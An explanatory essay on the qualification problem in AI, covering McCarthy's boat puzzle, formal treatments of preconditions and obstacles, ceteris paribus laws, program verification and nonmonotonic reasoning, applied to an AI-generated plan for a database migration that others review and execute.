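# The qualification problem: why no list of an action's preconditions is complete, and what AI plans can usefully declare

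## What the qualification problem is

The qualification problem is how to state and reason about when an action will succeed, given that nobody can list or check everything that might prevent it. It arises in artificial intelligence, logic and the philosophy of action. The computer scientist John McCarthy named it in 1977 while working out what a machine would have to know to act sensibly in the world. However many conditions a person lists for the success of an ordinary action, such as crossing a river in a boat, someone else can think of another circumstance that would make it fail.

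People handle this every day without noticing. They start a car or post a letter relying on two or three conditions and ignoring the rest. This becomes difficult when one party has to write the conditions down for another, as when a programmer writes them for a robot, or an AI system writes them for the people who must decide whether its plan goes ahead. If those people ask the system to declare every assumption its plan rests on, an honest answer has no obvious end. Someone therefore has to decide which assumptions to declare and how to treat the rest. Most of the distinctions that help with this come from the theory of action and predate these AI systems.

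### Actions, preconditions and plans

Researchers who write planning programs describe an action by two lists. Its preconditions are the conditions that must hold for the action to be possible and to have its usual effect. Its effects are whatever becomes true once somebody performs it. Two Stanford computer scientists, Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, a paper from 1988, use a toy household as one of their examples. It contains a table, a chest, a plant, a portrait, a bookcase with a television and a birdcage on its shelves, and two ventilation ducts under the floor. The only thing anyone can do there is move an object x to a place l:

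```
move(x, l)
  preconditions:  nothing is on x
                  nothing is on l, or l is the floor
                  l is not rounded
  effect:         x is on l
```

Planning researchers call such a description an operator. In the general case Ginsberg and Smith write p(a) for the preconditions of an action a, C(a) for the set of its effects, and do(a, s) for the situation that results when somebody does a in situation s. Every action then obeys a rule of this form:

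c ∈ C(a) ∧ holds(p(a), s) → holds(c, do(a, s))

In words: if c is one of the effects of a, and the preconditions of a hold in s, then c holds afterwards.

A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes. Suppose the television is on the chest and somebody wants the chest on the table. The operator doesn't allow moving the chest while something is on it, so the plan is move(television, floor) followed by move(chest, table). The only purpose of the first action is to satisfy a precondition of the second.

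The arrow in the rule means that the action always succeeds when the listed preconditions hold. Ginsberg and Smith intend the list for their household to be complete in this sense, and they can stipulate that it is because they invented the household.

With real robots nobody has that luxury. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem* (2001), starts from a similar rule for a robot r that moves a block u from v onto w:

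Poss(Move(r, u, v, w), s) ≡ u ≠ w ∧ v ≠ w ∧ Clear(u, s) ∧ On(u, v, s) ∧ Clear(w, s)

Poss stands for "is possible" and ≡ for "if and only if". He then imagines a robot, Robbie, that tries to move one unobstructed block from the table onto another and fails. Perhaps the block sticks to the table, the gripper has jammed, or Robbie is short of power. In each case, every condition on the right side of the rule is true but the left side is false, so the rule contradicts what happened. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasons from both the rule and the failure can make no usable predictions.

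An obstacle is a circumstance that stops an action from succeeding even though every listed precondition holds. Much of the literature calls this a "qualification", which gives the problem its name.

### McCarthy's boat

In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) approached the problem through a puzzle popular with AI researchers. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. The puzzle contains no information about how boats work, so a program solving it from an English description must get that from common knowledge, which McCarthy tried to write down. His simplest version was roughly that if a boat is at one point on the shore, and some things enter it, and somebody propels it to another point, and the things get out, then they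 will be at the other point.

This rule is too rigid to be true, he remarked, since a rowboat may leak or have no oars. One can amend the rule to cover leaks and oars, but then a critic demands another clause, that the upright exhaust stack of a diesel boat must not take a direct hit from "a cow turd dropped by a passing hawk", and after that a clause for some other event that no one has ever thought of.

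The hawk is a joke, but the event is possible, it would stop the engine, and no sensible person writing a rule about boats would have included it. McCarthy concluded that we need to be able to say that a boat can be used to cross water "unless something prevents it", and that we are unwilling to specify in advance what might prevent it. He saw that this wording only moves the difficulty, because anyone who wants to use the boat must now prove, or at least conjecture, that nothing prevents its use. In the same paper, he proposed a method for making that conjecture, which he called circumscription.

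Three years later McCarthy told the story again, at greater length and with more exasperation, in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of his 1980 paper on circumscription. You give the puzzle to a man who thinks for a while and then suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. You object that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge. The man, whom McCarthy calls a dunce, replies, "Well, they don't say there isn't a bridge." When you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter. When you rule out helicopters, he proposes a winged horse, or that the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two of them row. You give up and tell him the solution. He objects that the boat might have a leak or lack oars, and after you fix that omission, he suggests that a sea monster may swim up the river and swallow the boat.

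The dunce's bridge and helicopter are extra ways to reach the goal, while his leak and monster are obstacles that would make the intended solution fail. The puzzle mentions none of the four, but that does not rule them out. McCarthy points out that one could add the sentence "There is a bridge a mile upstream, and the boat has a leak" to the puzzle without contradicting it, and the standard solution would no longer work.

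McCarthy considers it cheating to add to the puzzle that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, because people solve it without being told this. They rely on a convention that a puzzle contains nothing beyond what its text and common sense supply. That convention does not hold in real life, where someone sitting on a river bank when six such people came along would treat "there is no bridge" as a hypothesis and might go and check.

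McCarthy also noticed that in ordinary speech we can refer to "something wrong with the boat" without knowing what it is. He thought a formal language should allow the same, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to express, in a formalism of their own, "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat."

The best-known example is about starting a car. Ginsberg and Smith credit it to McCarthy, and Thielscher does the same, citing them. Turning the key in the ignition starts the car only if there is fuel in the tank, the battery is connected, the wiring is intact, and there is no potato in the tailpipe. The potato is easier to describe and check for than the hawk, since a glance at the back of the car is enough. But nobody looks, and a driver who checked for everything equally improbable would never finish.

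### Expressing, writing and checking

The hawk and the potato cause trouble in different ways. Ginsberg and Smith distinguish three difficulties within the qualification problem. First, the language a system uses to describe the world may be unable to express an obstacle. Second, the language may be adequate, but there may be too many obstacles to write down. Third, someone may be able to write them all down, but the system could not check them all each time it considers an action.

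The household operator's vocabulary can describe only what is on what and which things are rounded. It can't express that a child has glued the television to its shelf, so even a diligent author can't write a precondition about glue. Likewise, a program whose terms cover only shores, boats and oars has no term for the hawk.

Ginsberg and Smith show why such a list is hard to write with an example of two blocks, A and B, on a floor. An obvious precondition for moving A to a given spot is that B isn't already there. But if a rod connects the blocks, moving A towards B's spot also moves B out of the way, so the precondition needs an exception for connected blocks. If a third block, C, sits behind B, then B can't move out of the way, and the exception needs its own exception. As the world becomes richer, whoever writes the list has to revise entries that were correct before, as well as add new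 ones.

If n separate blocks are on the floor, each has n − 1 places it cannot go because another block is there, which makes n(n − 1) obstacles in all. That is 90 obstacles for 10 blocks and 999,000 for 1,000 blocks, counting only the obstacles where something is in the way.

More memory and faster machines make preconditions easier to write and check, up to a point, but they don't help with an obstacle that the system cannot express. Ginsberg and Smith explicitly leave this difficulty aside, which is the one closest to the unforeseen event McCarthy describes.

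Thielscher adds a complication that would remain even if all three difficulties were solved. Suppose a driver has a short, complete list of preconditions and checks every item on it. He sees that the tailpipe is clear, walks round to the door and turns the key, but someone could have blocked the tailpipe after he looked. His check established only that the tailpipe was clear at that moment, and he needs it to be clear when he starts the car. The driver's check is a few seconds old by then, but a plan that someone approves in the afternoon and a machine carries out in the small hours relies on checks that are hours old.

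Thielscher concludes that "there is no potato in the tailpipe" should not count as a regular precondition. If it did, a reasoner would have to verify it, and rule out every other remote possibility, before predicting that the car will start. He wants the reasoner to assume that such conditions hold unless there is some hint of trouble or the engine unexpectedly fails to start.

### Neighbouring problems

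Writers often mention the qualification problem together with two others. One is the frame problem, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate rule for every fact it doesn't affect. For example, moving the television to the floor leaves the plant where it was, and a program needs some basis for concluding this.

The ramification problem is how to account for an action's indirect effects, which are too many to write into the action's description. If someone moves a bookcase onto one of a room's two ventilation ducts while a plant is blocking the other, the room becomes stuffy, although the operator for moving contains nothing about air.

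Both of these concern what the world is like after an action succeeds, whereas the qualification problem concerns whether it succeeds. McCarthy nevertheless thought the frame problem might turn out to be a special case of the qualification problem, though he admitted that the reduction was unfinished.

Confusingly, some authors use "qualification problem" for a related task, which is working out an action's unstated preconditions from general constraints that the system already has. Ginsberg and Smith's solution does this. Instead of listing obstacles, they use a general constraint, such as that two objects cannot be in the same place at the same time. The program computes what the world would be like after the action, ignoring that constraint, and then checks whether the result violates it. If it does, the action fails. The same method handles the potato example. An engine cannot run with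 a blocked exhaust, so a car with a potato in its tailpipe will not start.

They acknowledge that the constraint alone does not determine whether the obstacle stops the action or the action removes the obstacle. A strong enough robot arm might knock the second block aside, and a strong enough engine might blow the potato out. Their example is the space shuttle, which would still take off with a potato in its nozzle. Someone therefore has to specify which constraints can block each action.

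In 1994, Lin and Reiter claimed to have solved the qualification problem by deriving hidden preconditions from constraints. Their work is useful, but it answers a smaller question than McCarthy's. Vo and Foo (2005), in *Reasoning about Action*, call it a special case. Their list of things that must not happen if a gunshot is to kill includes an alien interfering with the bullet, and nobody has written a constraint from which that condition could be derived. Thielscher objects that preconditions derived from constraints are still regular preconditions, which one must prove to hold for a plan to be correct, whereas McCarthy was asking about conditions that one may assume without proof.

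Thielscher counts Ginsberg and Smith among those who narrowed the problem, while Vo and Foo credit them with formalising the original problem. I think both descriptions fit, because Ginsberg and Smith state the problem broadly but solve only a narrow version of it.

### Obstacles that block an action and obstacles that spoil it

Thielscher distinguishes strong qualifications, which make an action impossible, from weak ones, which let the agent perform the action but without its usual effect. He takes the distinction from a 1991 paper by Gelfond and colleagues. If Robbie's gripper jams, he cannot pick up the block, so the jam is a strong qualification. If he picks up the block and drops it halfway, the drop is a weak one. Similarly, missing oars are a strong qualification for rowing across the river, while a slow leak is a weak one because the party can row away from the bank but will not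 reach the other side.

Vo and Foo show why it would be a mistake to confuse the conditions for performing an action with the conditions for one of its effects. Firing a gun makes a loud noise, empties the cartridge and, in the logicians' standard example, kills the victim. If the victim is wearing a bulletproof jacket, only the last effect fails. But if the absence of a jacket were a precondition of shooting, a program given the fact that the victim is wearing one would have to conclude that nobody can fire the gun, and it could no longer correctly predict the bang.

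An agent usually discovers a strong obstacle immediately, because it tries to act and cannot. With a weak obstacle, the agent performs the action as planned but doesn't get the intended effect. Unless the plan includes a check of the result, the agent will go on to the next step as though the effect had occurred.

### Plans that somebody else reviews

In the examples so far, the one who makes the plan also carries it out. In *The Open Agency Model*, an essay from early 2023, Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, argues that for large and consequential tasks, different AI systems should do the planning and the acting. He contrasts this with the familiar picture of a single powerful AI agent that has its own goals, forms its plans internally and acts on them. In his proposal, generative models, which produce varied outputs in response to a prompt, put forward many alternative plans, most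 of which get thrown away. Other systems criticise and compare the plans. Separate agents with limited tasks then carry out the chosen plan in increments, under a schedule and a budget, while further systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025), Drexler has humans choose among plans, with AI advisers competing to find problems. He notes that human organisations already divide work in a similar way. His example in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his views, is spaceflight, where planning teams, decision-makers and operational units get a spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understands everything. These divisions are between roles, and Drexler allows that a single type of highly capable model could fill any or all of them.

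A commenter on the 2023 essay asked what this approach adds beyond giving an organisation some AI tools, and worried that it would be slow. The worry seems fair for tasks that need quick decisions, and Drexler himself exempts driving and board games. But the approach has at least one definite benefit. When one component proposes a plan, a second judges it and a third executes it, the plan has to exist outside the component that produced it, in a form the others can use. Drexler adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection".

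It is a short step from there to asking plans to state their assumptions, although Drexler does not lay down such a rule. The plan generator took various things for granted when it composed the steps. The evaluator can judge whether the steps fit together but has to guess at what was assumed. The executor, which neither wrote nor judged the plan, may find that circumstances have changed, with no indication that the plan depended on the old ones. If the plan for the river crossing includes the premise "there are oars in the boat", the evaluator can send somebody to look, and an executor that finds no oars in the morning knows to stop and report back. A declared assumption is a premise that a plan openly states as something its success depends on.

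If McCarthy's dunce evaluated plans, none would ever pass, because he could always ask for another assumption that the plan depends on.

A single invented plan will serve as the example from here on. A company keeps its customer database on an old server and wants it on a new one by morning. During the afternoon an AI agent, acting as plan generator, writes a plan for the move. An evaluator reviews the plan before the end of the working day, and an executor carries it out overnight, in four steps:

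1. Copy every record from the old server to the new one.
2. Compare the new copy with the old one, record by record.
3. Switch the users over, so that the company's staff and programs read from the new copy and write to it.
4. Delete the old copy.

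## Whether a complete list is impossible

McCarthy's critic can always demand another condition. That might mean that no complete list of an action's preconditions is possible, or only that the critic never gets tired. The case for impossibility runs as follows:

1. An action produces its effect through a process that takes time, and events outside that process can interrupt it.
2. No vocabulary fixed beforehand has terms for every kind of event that could interrupt it.
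3. Anyone who writes a finite list of specific conditions has to write it in some vocabulary fixed beforehand.
4. So for every such list there is a possible case in which all the conditions on it hold and the action still fails.

A specific condition names a particular state of affairs, such as "there are oars in the boat". The condition "nothing prevents the crossing" is not specific in this sense.

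Rowing across a river takes minutes and copying a large database takes hours, so something can go wrong partway through. Other acts leave no time for that. John Stuart Mill, in *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), mentions the royal assent that turns a bill into law. The monarch gives it only once everything else is in place, so the bill becomes law at once and there is no process to interrupt.

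Legal acts have exceptions too, though. In *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights* (1949), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a student who knows what a valid contract requires (at least two parties, an offer, an acceptance and so on) still can't tell when there is one. The student also has to learn what can follow the word "unless", such as that one party lied, threatened the other or was insane. Hart borrowed the word "defeasible" from property law for such concepts. One could restate the exceptions as a single positive requirement, "true, full and free consent", but Hart thought this misleading, because lawyers explain the phrase by going back to the exceptions. Still, a textbook could in principle list every defence that the law recognises on a given day, because courts and legislatures decide what defeats a contract. The same method wouldn't produce a complete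 list of what can sink a boat, because no authority decides what belongs on it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. McCarthy's unwillingness to say in advance what might stop a boat doesn't establish that premise, since people can be unwilling to do things they could do. The history of science provides better evidence. *Provisoes*, by the philosopher Carl Hempel (1988), mentions a photographic plate that turned black in a closed desk drawer. Hempel credits the discovery to Röntgen, although the story is usually told of Henri Becquerel, who in 1896 had left uranium salts in a drawer with his plates. Ten years earlier, a careful photographer listing everything that could spoil a plate would have written down light, damp, heat and chemicals, but could not have added this kind of radiation, because no language yet had a term for it. One such case doesn't prove that every vocabulary has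 gaps, but there is no good reason to think that ours is the first without any.

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a list can exclude things that its language has no words for. Suppose the first condition for crossing the river is that nothing exists within a hundred miles except the six people, the boat, the water and the air. This condition uses only simple words and rules out hawks, sea monsters and things no one has thought of, although no real river satisfies it.

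Bertrand Russell made the general point in 1913, in *On the Notion of Cause*. If you put a penny in a machine, a train ticket comes out, unless an earthquake overturns the machine first. To guarantee the ticket, you have to count the state of the surroundings as part of the cause. The more of the surroundings you include, the less likely the same combination is to recur, and Russell thought the probability was almost nil once you include all of them.

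The surroundings that could affect a ten-hour copy extend ten light-hours from the server, more than twice the distance to Neptune, because nothing travels faster than light. If physics is deterministic, a full description of everything within that distance when the copy begins would be enough to determine whether it succeeds. But that description would be useless as a precondition, because it would apply to only one night.

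The argument therefore allows for a list that guarantees success, but it counts against one that ordinary situations also satisfy, which is the kind a planner needs.

### Existence, writing and checking

People who call a complete list impossible may mean that no finite list exists, that nobody could write the list, or that nobody could confirm that everything on it holds.

In *Circumscription and philosophy*, an unfinished draft, McCarthy (1979) wrote that stating the conditions for an action seemed to take "an infinite amount of detail". Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, notes that some philosophers find it plausible that an exact statement of a scientific generalisation would, similarly, have to be infinitely long. But a short statement can sometimes exclude infinitely many obstacles. A hole in the hull can have any of infinitely many sizes and positions, and "the hull is watertight"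 excludes them all. Whether a finite list exists depends on whether there are general terms that cover the obstacles.

Hempel used an example with magnets to show what a scientist has to assume before a theory yields a prediction. If a bar magnet is broken in two and the halves are hung close together on long threads, someone who knows the theory of magnetism would expect them to swing into a straight line. A draught or a strong magnetic field from elsewhere would prevent this, and nothing in the theory excludes either. The prediction therefore needs a further assumption, which Hempel called a proviso, that no factors affect the outcome in this case except those already taken into account. Anyone who makes this assumption is claiming that the description of the magnets is true and also includes everything that affects them.

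He then turned to two stars that orbit each other. To predict their motion from gravity alone, an astronomer must assume that there are no electric, magnetic or frictional forces at work, no radiation pressure, and no "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences". Celestial mechanics has no terms for most of these. Yet Hempel could state the proviso in a line, using a point he credits to Michael Friedman: the f in Newton's f = ma stands for the total force on a body. The proviso is that, for each star,

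f = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the stars, r is the distance between them and G is the gravitational constant. In words, the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. An angel that pushed one of the stars would change f, so the equation excludes angels without mentioning them.

This condition is finite and has real content, and Hempel wrote it in a vocabulary that Newton had fixed three centuries earlier. So such a condition sometimes exists and can be written down. But to check whether f equals the gravitational pull, an astronomer has to add up the forces she knows about and then assume, as Hempel pointed out, that she has left none out. She could work out f from how the stars accelerate, but only after they have moved.

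The impossibility is hardest to escape when someone has to check the preconditions. "Nothing will interrupt the copy" is a claim about the whole night, so nobody can finish checking it until morning, but the evaluator has to decide in the afternoon whether to begin. Even a condition that anyone can inspect may change before the action starts, as with Thielscher's tailpipe. The driver could post a guard beside it, but then the plan would depend on the guard.

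### The clause that completes any list

An easy way to complete the list is to say that the boat has oars and no leak, and then add "and nothing else prevents the crossing". Every obstacle, known or unknown, then violates a condition on the list. The argument above allows only specific conditions, which excludes this clause, and a critic could reasonably reply that it excludes the obvious answer.

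In the 1979 draft, McCarthy considered a sentence saying that people can use a tool for its intended purpose unless something prevents its use. "Considered purely extensionally", he wrote, it "conveys no information". Considering a sentence extensionally means asking only which cases make it true, and this one is true in every case, because whenever people can't use the tool, something prevents its use. But he thought the sentence differed from a mere tautology in its practical effect, because "it suggests forming a plan to use the tool".

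The sentence "you can cross a river on a piano unless something prevents it" is extensionally as true as the sentence about the boat, since something always does prevent it. Nobody would plan a crossing around it, though. McCarthy's sentence is useful because it pairs boats with rivers, which gives a planner somewhere to start. The words "unless something prevents it" let the planner go ahead without proving that nothing will. But they give the evaluator nothing to look up, and they don't help an executor that has run into trouble find out what is wrong.

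Mill gave the clause more content. He held that the real cause of an event is the sum of all its conditions, positive and negative. When an army is surprised because the sentinel was off his post, the sentinel's absence is a negative condition, because he would have prevented the surprise if he had been there. Mill thought that listing every negative condition would be "very prolix", so he put them under one heading, the absence of preventing or counteracting causes.

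He thought he could do this because causes mostly counteract one another by the same laws that produce their own effects. Gravity slows a rising ball by the same law that makes a dropped ball fall. An alkali takes the sourness out of an acid because the two combine to form something else. Someone who knows what gravity and alkalis do can therefore work out where they will interfere, without a separate list of interferences.

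A clause such as "nothing counteracts the boat" helps only with causes that the reader already knows about. A sailor will take it to exclude leaks, currents and sandbanks, but someone who has never seen a boat will learn very little from it. If a plan contains such a clause, its writer and its evaluator can agree on the words while having different conditions in mind.

### Ceteris paribus laws

Philosophers of science have argued about the same clause under its Latin name, *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) starts with the law that when demand for a product rises and supply stays constant, the price rises. As stated, the law is false, because sellers may not know that demand has risen, buyers may behave irrationally, or a natural disaster may disrupt the market. If an economist adds "unless something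 interferes", the law may mean only that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

Lange (1993) had put this as a dilemma: many accepted laws, and not only in economics, are either false or empty. A heated metal bar won't expand in proportion to its change in temperature if someone is hammering on its ends. Snell's law, which relates the angles at which light enters and leaves the boundary between two materials, requires particular temperatures and pressures and no electrical potential difference across the boundary. Physicists generally leave such conditions out when they state the law.

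Lange's own answer was that scientists in a field share an understanding of when a law applies, although they can't state all of it at once. *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* gives the everyday example that every commissioned officer in the eighteenth-century British navy was an aristocrat, unless he was an aristocrat's protégé, there was fraud, he had been especially gallant as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". A reader can guess that a large bribe might count as another exception but a change in the weather wouldn't.

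Earman and Roberts objected that if the agreement is unspoken, scientists could change it without saying so. After seeing the data, scientists could decide that some inconvenient factor had been an interference all along. Astrologers defend the link between birth times and personality in this way, insisting that only a qualified astrologer can tell when it holds.

In one of Hempel's cases, Robert Millikan measured the electric charges on small drops of oil and found that all were whole-number multiples of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft ran similar experiments and got smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust had settled on the drops, that the drops had evaporated, or that the battery was running down. Ehrenhaft tried carefully to exclude such factors and still got deviant results. Nobody ever fully explained them, though they turned out not to be generally reproducible. Millikan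 also recorded deviant measurements in his laboratory diaries but didn't publish them, and for some he hadn't even guessed at a cause. Other work supported his conclusion and he won the Nobel Prize, but a scientist who was wrong could have offered the same excuses.

Such an excuse is sometimes a good one. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

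In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a way to keep such laws from being empty. As Earman and Roberts restate it, the law "all Fs are Gs, other things being equal" is true and has content if three conditions are met:

- F and G are properties of a kind that can appear in scientific laws.
- For every F that is not G, there is an independent explanation of the failure.
- There is at least one actual F, and either the law explains why it is G or there is an independent explanation of why it isn't.

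An explanation of a failure is independent if it also explains something else that neither follows from the failure nor causally depends on it. Neptune passes this test because it explains both the disturbance in Uranus's orbit and a point of light seen through a telescope. "Something must have interfered" does not pass because it explains only the failure.

Earman and Roberts object that far too many claims meet Pietroski and Rey's conditions. One is that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. A rubber ball doesn't conduct electricity, but its molecular structure explains why. That structure also explains some of the ball's thermal properties, so the explanation is independent. The same goes for every other sphere that doesn't conduct, so the claim meets the conditions.

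This example has the same problem as the piano example. There is a good explanation for every round object that doesn't conduct electricity, but being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. To rule out the example, we would have to require that F be relevant to G, and Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone can explain this relevance without already relying on the idea of a law.

The objection shows that the proposal is not a sufficient condition for a law, but requiring independent explanations still helps someone who has to judge an excuse. Copying records is clearly relevant to having a copy of them. If the copy stops at two in the morning and the executor blames the network, other programs on the same network should also have lost their connections at two.

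Earman and Roberts think that if scientists know the conditions, they can write them into the law and drop the "ceteris paribus" clause, and that if they don't, there is no definite claim to test. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) later suggest that "ceteris paribus" is used in scientific work to point to more respectable claims. They would presumably treat "nothing goes wrong with the network" the same way and ask which claims about the network its author had in mind.

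### Closed models

Complete lists do exist where somebody has decided in advance what can happen. A closed model is a description that fixes beforehand every state and event that can occur. The missionaries puzzle becomes one in a version that *Missionaries and Cannibals* attributes to Amarel, who described each state by three numbers: the missionaries, the cannibals and the boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. If there are m missionaries and c cannibals on the starting bank, two cannibals can safely cross from it if and only if:

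- the boat is on the starting bank
- c ≥ 2
- m = 0 or m ≥ c − 2
- m = 3 or 3 − m ≥ 5 − c

The last two lines ensure that the cannibals don't outnumber any missionaries on either bank. This list is complete, and a doubter could confirm it by checking all 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations of the three numbers. The dunce can't object that the boat leaks, because no combination represents a leak. McCarthy suspected that the only sure way to silence the dunce would be to write this representation out in English.

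Early planning systems worked inside closed models too. STRIPS, a planning program from around 1970, kept a complete description of its domain, as Ginsberg and Smith note. The robot Shakey pushed regularly shaped blocks around and, according to Thielscher, did not have to allow for unexpected disturbances in its environment.

Computer scientists can calculate complete preconditions for programs. In 1975, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition of a program S for a desired result R, written wp(S, R). It is the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with R true. "Weakest" means that it rules out no starting state that would have worked. Two rules are enough for a simple program:

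wp(x := E, R) = R with E in place of x

wp(S₁; S₂, R) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, R))

The first rule covers a line that assigns the value E to the variable x. The second covers two lines in sequence, working backwards from the last.

Suppose a program has to work out whether the database will fit on the new server's disk, with all sizes in gigabytes:

```
used := used + size
free := capacity − used
```

The desired result is free ≥ 0. Working backwards, the second line turns this into capacity − used ≥ 0. The first line turns that into capacity − (used + size) ≥ 0, which is the same as

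size ≤ capacity − used

On a 500-gigabyte disk with 180 gigabytes in use, a database satisfies the condition if it is no larger than 320 gigabytes. All starting states that satisfy the condition, and only those, lead to the desired result, so the list is complete.

That guarantee covers only four numbers, not the server's physical disk. The value of capacity may come from the manufacturer's label, which includes space the operating system reserves for itself. Another program may write a 50-gigabyte log file just after these two lines run, so the database no longer fits even though free is still 0 or more. The power may fail between the first line and the second.

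A programmer who thinks of the log file can add it to the model and calculate a new weakest precondition, which will again be complete for everything in the model. But she can't calculate whether the machine behaves as the model describes. She has to examine the machine to find out, and her examination will be incomplete, just as anyone's check of a boat would be.

The program that writes the log file belongs to what engineers call the environment, meaning everything that a piece of software interacts with. In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002), Dimitra Giannakopoulou, Corina Păsăreanu and Howard Barringer showed how to compute the weakest assumption about the environment that a component needs. The component must have finitely many states, and there must be a property that it is supposed to preserve, such as that some bad event never happens. In outline, the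 method is:

1. Combine the component and the property into one diagram of states and events, with an error state for any violation.
2. Treat the events that the environment takes no part in as internal.
3. Mark as an error every state from which internal events alone can lead to the error state, since no environment could prevent that. If the starting state gets marked, no environment is good enough.
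4. Otherwise, group together the states that the environment cannot tell apart, and count a group as an error if any state in it is one.
5. Remove the errors. The sequences of events that remain are the ones that the environment may allow.

Suppose a copy program has two states, idle and copying. The event *start* takes it from idle to copying, and *finish* takes it back. Other programs can *write* to the old database at any time, but the required property is that none of them does so between *start* and *finish*. A write during copying leads to the error state, while a write when the program is idle does no harm. If the other programs take part in *start* and *finish*, the weakest assumption that guarantees the property is that they don't write between the two.

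Now suppose that *start* is internal. Idle and copying are then indistinguishable to the other programs, so step 4 puts these states in one group. Since a write from that group could lead to an error, the weakest assumption becomes that the other programs never write. In both versions, the property is guaranteed to hold exactly when the environment satisfies the assumption.

On a real server, the guarantee depends on whether *start*, *finish* and *write* cover everything that matters. If an administrator corrects a customer's address by hand, that is a write, but the person who built the model may have thought only of writes by programs. If the disk develops a fault during the copy, the property still holds because nobody has written anything, but the copy is bad.

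### The copy step

For the first step of the database plan, the evaluator can reasonably ask the plan generator to state the two conditions just calculated: that the database fits in the free space, and that nobody writes to the old database during the copy. Each is a complete answer to a narrow problem and takes one line to state. The evaluator can check the free space that afternoon, and the executor should check it again before starting. Nobody can check the second condition in advance, but the company can make it true, for example by locking the old database against changes for the night.

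Neither condition guarantees that the copy will succeed. The cooling may fail, or a cleaner may unplug the server to use the socket. The electronics that manage the disk may report lost records as stored. The plan generator can add all three to its list, and the evaluator can still find a fourth. A complete list is impossible for this step, and for any other action outside a closed model, in the sense that any list of conditions that could be met on an ordinary night will leave some way for the action to fail. Such failures may still be unlikely, and the two calculated conditions may still be worth stating.

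The unplugged server is a strong obstacle, but the faulty controller is a weak one, so the executor could miss it. A list of causes could prevent this only if whoever wrote it had thought of the controller. The comparison in step 2 should find a missing record even if no one foresaw the cause, as long as it reads what is actually on the new disk.

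## Assuming by default that nothing interferes

An evaluator that waited for proof that nothing would interrupt the copy would never approve the plan. People in the same position assume that nothing will interrupt it, and change their minds if they learn otherwise. Ordinary deduction doesn't allow conclusions that new information can overturn, so from the late 1970s logicians looked for forms of reasoning that do.

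### Why deduction is not enough

Suppose we tell a program that a boat has oars and no leak, and that any such boat can cross the river. The program deduces that the party can cross. Then we tell it that a sea monster is waiting in midstream. In ordinary logic the old conclusion still follows, so if the program also has a rule that nobody can cross a river with a monster in it, it now has a contradiction.

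Logicians call this property monotonicity. If K and L are collections of facts and ⊢ means "proves", then:

if K ⊢ q and K ⊆ L, then L ⊢ q

Whatever follows from a set of facts K also follows from any larger set L that contains K. McCarthy explains why in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a section of his 1980 paper. A proof is a list of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines. Each line is still justified when premises are added, so a proof from K is also a proof from L.

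Mathematicians want this, since a theorem ought to stay proved. But it makes "unless something prevents it" very hard to use. A programmer can write the rule

¬Prevented → Cross

where ¬ means "not", and the rule is true. To apply it, though, the program has to prove that nothing prevents the crossing, and no number of facts about oars and leaks will prove that. If the programmer adds ¬Prevented as an axiom instead, the program can cross, but it can't give the axiom up when the monster appears. A planner needs non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can remove a conclusion drawn earlier.

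### Circumscription

McCarthy's method, circumscription, is to conjecture that a predicate applies only to the things that the known facts force it to apply to. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, put this into a formula:

K(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

K(P) stands for the known facts, which mention a property P. K(Φ) is the same facts with Φ in place of P, and ∀x means "for every x". So if a property Φ fits everything known about P, and only things that are P have it, then everything that is P has the property Φ.

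Suppose the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, and let Φ be the property of being A, B or C. Φ fits the facts, and everything that has it is a block, so the formula implies that A, B and C are the only blocks. If we add the fact that D is a block, Φ no longer fits the facts and the conclusion no longer follows.

McCarthy applied the same step to obstacles. His rule for moving blocks is that a block ends up where someone moves it unless something prevents the move, and he listed three things that can:

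- one of the two objects is not a block
- one of them has something on top of it
- the block to be moved is too heavy

To plan moving block A onto block C, a program circumscribes "prevents" in these facts. It lets Φ be a property that nothing has. This fits the facts only if A and C are blocks with nothing on them and A is not too heavy. If the program can establish those conditions, it can conclude from the formula that nothing prevents the move.

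The program still has to deal with the obstacles on its list, but until it gets new information, it can assume that there are no others. It may even conjecture that a listed condition holds. For example, it can assume that A isn't too heavy if none of the facts it has imply that it is. McCarthy pointed out that the result is only as good as the program's search for relevant facts.

Sometimes the facts imply that one of two things has a property, but not which one. If a program knows only that A or B is a block, circumscription lets it conclude that either A is the only block or B is, but gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

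### Default rules

Raymond Reiter published a different method in 1980, the same year as McCarthy's paper. A default rule of the kind that matters here has this form:

α : β / β

In words: if α holds, and β is consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts, conclude β. With "x is a bird" for α and "x can fly" for β, the rule lets a reasoner conclude that a given bird flies until it learns that the bird is a penguin. For actions, Ginsberg and Smith describe a default with nothing before the colon, so that it applies everywhere:

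: ¬disabled(a, s) / ¬disabled(a, s)

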